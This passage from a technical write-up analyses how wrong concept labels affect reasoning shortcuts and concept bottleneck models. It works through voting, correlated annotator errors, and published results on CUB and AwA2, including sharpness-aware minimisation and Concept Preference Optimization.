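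Takemura and colleagues prove that repair never removes the intended mapping, but the proof assumes that each pin is copied from that mapping. If someone mistakenly entered (3, 1, 2, 0) as the intended mapping in the four-output example, the initial check against the rules would not catch the error, because both sums are correct. Repair would then add pins until (3, 1, 2, 0) was the only mapping left.

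### One wrong label in the four-output example

In this example, the intended mapping is (0, 1, 2, 3), and labels on $n_0$ and $n_1$ are enough to identify it. The table shows what remains if one of these two labels is wrong. These cases are not in the paper.

| Wrong label | Outputs must have different values | Outputs may share values |
|---|---|---|
| $n_0$ as 1 | No mapping, error shows | (1, 1, 2, 2) |
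| $n_0$ as 2 | No mapping, error shows | (2, 1, 2, 1) |
| $n_0$ as 3 | (3, 1, 2, 0) | (3, 1, 2, 0) |
| $n_1$ as 0 | No mapping, error shows | (0, 0, 3, 3) |
| $n_1$ as 2 | (0, 2, 1, 3) | (0, 2, 1, 3) |
| $n_1$ as 3 | No mapping, error shows | (0, 3, 0, 3) |

If outputs must have different values, four of the six errors lead to a contradiction. The other two swap the values within a pair, which leaves both sums correct. If outputs may share values, any two answers fit exactly one valid mapping, so no error leads to a contradiction. Ordinary training does not force outputs to have different values, so the last column is safer to rely on.

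A third label can expose the errors on $n_0$. If $n_0$ is wrongly labelled 3, the first sum requires $n_3$ to be 0, which contradicts a correct label of 3 on $n_3$. A label on $n_2$ would not help, because the wrong assignment (3, 1, 2, 0) already has the right value there. The label on $n_3$ is redundant when the other labels are correct, which is why it can serve as a check and why uncertainty sampling never selects it.

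The contradiction doesn't show which label is wrong. If both $n_0$ and $n_3$ have the label 3, either could be the mistake. Errors are easier to correct in the modulo-3 example, because its three valid mappings differ on every output. If there is only one label and it is wrong, it always selects a shortcut. With two labels, any single error causes a contradiction. With three, the intended mapping still matches two labels after a single error, while each shortcut matches at most one, so we can also correct the error. Error-correcting codes work the same way, by keeping valid messages far enough apart that a few errors cannot turn one into another.

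A wrong label can also affect concepts that nobody annotated. On MNIST-EvenOdd, if annotators label every 4 as a 9, the extractor can get the training sums right only by mapping the even digits 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 to 5, 7, 9, 1 and 3, which are all wrong. A correct label on the digit 9 contradicts this mapping only if different digits must have different values. If annotators also label every 9 as a 4, the wrong labels satisfy that requirement too.

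### What it costs to repeat labels

Suppose two labels on yes-or-no concepts are enough to identify the intended mapping, and each label is wrong with a probability of 10%. If the errors are independent, both labels are correct with probability $0.9^2 = 81\%$. With three labels per concept and a majority vote, the probability that one concept is right becomes

$$0.9^3 + 3 \times 0.9^2 \times 0.1 = 97.2\%$$

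Both concepts are then right about 94% of the time, but this takes six labels instead of two. Asking a third annotator only when the first two disagree gives the same result with an average of 4.4 labels.

Collecting repeated labels matters more when a task needs labels for many concepts. With one label for each of the 21 concepts in the driving task, all 21 are correct only 11% of the time. Taking a majority vote over three labels per concept raises this to 55%, and over five labels to 83%.

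Checking labels against the rules can sometimes take fewer labels than voting. In the four-output example, annotators could label all four outputs and relabel any pair whose sum is not 3. If 10% of labels are wrong, and all wrong values are equally likely, this takes about five labels on average. Fewer than 1% of the accepted label sets contain an error, compared with 19% when annotators label two outputs once each. A pair with errors passes only if both labels are wrong and still add up to 3.

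### When annotators make the same mistake

These calculations assume independent errors. That is reasonable for slips, such as a misclick or a moment of inattention, if different people provide the labels, but not when the image itself is misleading. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (Penaloza, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an annotator who labels red wings as brown because of the lighting. Two more annotators looking at the same photograph would probably make the same mistake.

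Suppose half of the 10% error rate comes from images that every annotator mislabels. Three votes on each of two concepts then get both right 89% of the time instead of 94%, and more votes cannot raise this above 90%. Labelling a second photograph of the same bird could help more than another vote on the first. But if annotators misunderstand the concept, they will repeat the error in every photograph. This may have happened with the left-turn labels in BDD-OIA, if annotators ticked only one reason for each action.

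Real errors are often unevenly distributed. Penaloza and colleagues cite a finding by Luccioni and Rolnick that 12% of the animal images in ImageNet's validation set have a wrong label, but in some classes more than 90% do. A vote would work well for most classes but confirm the wrong answer in classes where most labels are wrong. Training can also make a correct label wrong, because networks often train on randomly cropped images and a crop may cut out the feature that the label describes.

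### Outvoting a wrong label

A pin is a hard constraint, but the supervision loss sums over all labels. Suppose ten images of red lights look the same to the network, and nine are correctly labeled "red light" while one is labeled "no red light". The loss is lowest when the network gives "red light" a probability of 90% for each image, so it still classifies all ten correctly, but with less confidence.

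For yes-or-no concepts, the correct value remains the most common label as long as fewer than half of the labels are wrong. For digits, it can remain the most common despite more random errors, because these are spread over nine wrong values. Even if 80% of the labels on images of a 4 are wrong, 20% are still 4, while each wrong value has only about 9%. This protection disappears if annotators consistently confuse 4 with 9. It is also weaker in a large network, which can memorise a mislabelled image instead of treating it like the others.

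Task labels can also override wrong concept labels. On the full MNIST-Addition data, reading 4 as 9 would make many sums wrong, so the task loss penalizes the error. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the task loss doesn't penalize it once the model's readings of the other even digits have also shifted.

*Right for the Right Reasons* sets each prototype to the average of its labelled examples, so when a value has only one example, no correct examples offset a wrong label. If the only example for "4" is a 9, the prototype lands among the 9s and no prototype is near the 4s. With five examples, one of them a 9, the prototype moves only a fifth of the way towards the 9s. The boundary between the two digits then moves from halfway between the 4s and the 9s to 60% of the way towards the 9s, and most images stay on the correct side. The prototypes of values without examples would also move, because the method starts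 them near the average of the known ones. These effects follow from the formula. The paper's main experiments do not add wrong labels.

### Flipped labels on birds and animals

Most controlled tests of wrong concept labels use concept bottleneck models, which learn the step from concepts to answers. In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped yes-or-no concept labels in two image datasets. CUB has about 12,000 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as beak shape and wing colour. AwA2 has about 37,000 photographs of 50 kinds of animals, with 85 concepts.

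The table gives percentage accuracy on CUB, averaged over three runs. In separate training, the concept extractor and the species classifier each learn from the concept labels. In joint training, the species labels also influence the extractor.

| Flipped labels | Concepts, separate | Species, separate | Concepts, joint | Species, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93.8 | 57.7 | 85.9 | 75.2 |
| 20% | 91.6 | 50.3 | 78.4 | 69.2 |
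| 30% | 89.1 | 23.3 | 67.6 | 59.8 |
| 40% | 85.4 | 4.0 | 57.3 | 50.1 |

With clean labels, separate training reached 96.5% on the concepts and 74.3% on the species. Flipping 10% of the labels therefore lowered the concept score by fewer than three points but the species score by almost 17. The researchers also tested wrong species labels and found that wrong concept labels alone did nearly as much damage as wrong concept and species labels together.

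Joint training preserved most of the model's species accuracy but made its concepts less accurate. On AwA2, when 40% of the labels were wrong, the joint model's species accuracy fell only from 88.8% to 81.7%, while its concept accuracy fell from 77.8% to 57.4%. The classifier can learn to use whatever the extractor outputs, even if the outputs no longer match the concepts they are named after.

Wrong labels also damaged the learned classifier itself. Park and colleagues replaced every predicted concept with its true value at test time. The model trained separately on clean labels then identified 99.8% of the birds, but the one trained with 40% of the labels flipped identified only 53.1%.

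### Why a few concepts suffer most

The flipped labels were spread evenly, but they reduced accuracy much more for some concepts than for others. About 23% of the concepts on CUB lost more accuracy than average, and Park and colleagues call these susceptible. Some concepts will always be worse than average, but the gap here is surprisingly large. With 20% of labels flipped, accuracy was 66.5% on the susceptible concepts and 99.0% on the rest. With 40% flipped, it was 39.6% and 98.6%.

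Park and colleagues suggest that ambiguous meaning and rarity make concepts vulnerable to wrong labels. Rarity matters because the same rate of flipped labels makes a larger share of a rare trait's "present" labels false. Suppose 100 of 1,000 birds have a trait. If 10% of labels are flipped, the trait is marked as present correctly in 90 images and wrongly in another 90, so half of the "present" labels are false. If 40% are flipped, 60 are correct and 360 are false, which is about 86% false. For a trait that half of the birds have, the shares of false labels are only 10% and 40%.

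An accuracy of 39.6% on yes-or-no concepts is worse than random guessing, possibly because the network mostly predicts "absent" for rare traits, even in birds that have them. These traits often mattered for the answer. In 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts that most influenced the classifier coincided with susceptible ones.

Consistent errors can harm a learned classifier less than random ones. Park and colleagues asked ChatGPT to annotate each bird species with the same concepts. Its annotations were only 21.8% similar to the human ones, yet the model trained on them still identified 68.5% of the birds, a loss of 5.8 points. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by almost three times as much. A likely reason is that ChatGPT made the same errors for every image of a species, so the classifier could learn them as part of that species' description, which fixed rules could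 not do.

### Remedies that were tested

Park and colleagues first changed the optimiser to sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update at a nearby point where the loss is higher. This favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. With 20% of labels flipped on CUB, it raised concept accuracy from 91.6% to 92.5% and species accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2%. Accuracy on the susceptible concepts rose by about four points. However, species accuracy rose by 4.7 points even with clean labels, so much of the benefit may have little to do with wrong labels.

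The paper also compares sharpness-aware minimisation with label smoothing and symmetric cross-entropy. It describes sharpness-aware minimisation as better in all conditions, but with 30% flipped labels its species accuracy was 26.6%, compared with 27.0% for symmetric cross-entropy, a difference well within the variation between runs. Sharpness-aware minimisation had clearly higher concept accuracy, at 90.0% compared with 81.6%.

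In the second remedy, a person corrects the concepts the trained model is least certain about. With 20% of labels flipped, ten such corrections per image raised species accuracy from 50.3% to 82.0%, while ten random corrections raised it to 62.1%. With 40% flipped, ten corrections raised it only from 4.0% to 10.7%. This remedy also requires a person for every new image, and it depends on the model being uncertain where it is wrong. A model with a shortcut may be confident in its wrong concepts.

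Penaloza and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, Concept Preference Optimization (CPO), samples a concept value from the model's own prediction. If the sample matches the annotation, nothing changes. If it differs, training moves the model towards the annotated value. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to that value. Ordinary cross-entropy pulls towards it with strength $1-p$, while the average pull of CPO is

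$$(1-p)^2$$

At $p = 10\%$, the two strengths are 0.9 and 0.81, so CPO hardly weakens the pull of a wrong label that the model still gives a low probability. At $p = 90\%$, they are 0.1 and 0.01, so the pull almost disappears once the model gives a label a high probability. This should slow down the memorising of wrong labels. For the ten red lights with one wrong label, the pulls balance at a probability of 75% instead of 90%, so the model still favours the majority label but with less confidence.

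The paper proves that wrong labels change the gradient of CPO no more than that of cross-entropy. This is weak support by itself, because halving the cross-entropy loss would also halve the change. The experiments are better evidence. In one, the researchers altered labels within groups of related concepts, such as wing colours. The table gives species accuracy and concept AUC on CUB, in per cent, for jointly trained models. AUC is the probability that the model scores an image with the concept higher than one without it, so guessing gives 50%.

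| Altered concept groups | Species, cross-entropy | Species, CPO | Concept AUC, cross-entropy | Concept AUC, CPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.3 | 80.0 | 93.7 | 95.2 |
| 20% | 71.9 | 79.3 | 85.1 | 89.3 |
| 40% | 68.2 | 78.0 | 65.2 | 69.5 |

CPO almost preserved the species score, but its concept AUC fell by 26 points. Its advantage on the concepts was only about four points at both error rates. In another test, the researchers flipped 10% of the labels where the original annotators had been most confident, rising to 40% where they had been least confident. CPO again did better, with a species accuracy of 79.3% compared with 73.3%, and a concept AUC of 91.3% compared with 87.6%. However, on CelebA, a dataset of faces, CPO lowered concept AUC from 87.3% to 85.7% when no label errors were added.

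### What carries over to fixed rules

The results on separately trained extractors should carry over best, because those extractors learn only from concept labels, not from the classifier. So rare concepts are probably vulnerable in driving scenes too. Both training remedies could also be used with an extractor that feeds fixed rules, though neither paper tests this.

The task scores carry over less well. Wrong concept labels cannot change fixed rules, so correcting every concept at test time always restores the right answer, but the rules also can't be adjusted to compensate for misnamed concepts. If a wrong label contradicts the task label, the concept and task losses conflict, as they do for left turns in BDD-OIA. If the wrong label fits another valid mapping, the task loss can help spread the error to other concepts, as with the even digits.

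None of the experiments on MNIST-EvenOdd, Kand-Logic or BDD-OIA described earlier adds wrong concept labels on purpose, so these predictions lack a direct test on a reasoning-shortcut benchmark. MNIST-EvenOdd would suit such a test well. Researchers could change 80% of the labels on 4s and 9s to random wrong digits in one set of runs, and swap 4 and 9 in only 60% of these labels in another. In theory, the extractor should still learn the correct digits in the first set, because the correct label remains more common than any single wrong one. The swapped labels should lead it to the shortcut that exchanges even and odd digits, which still gets every training sum right.
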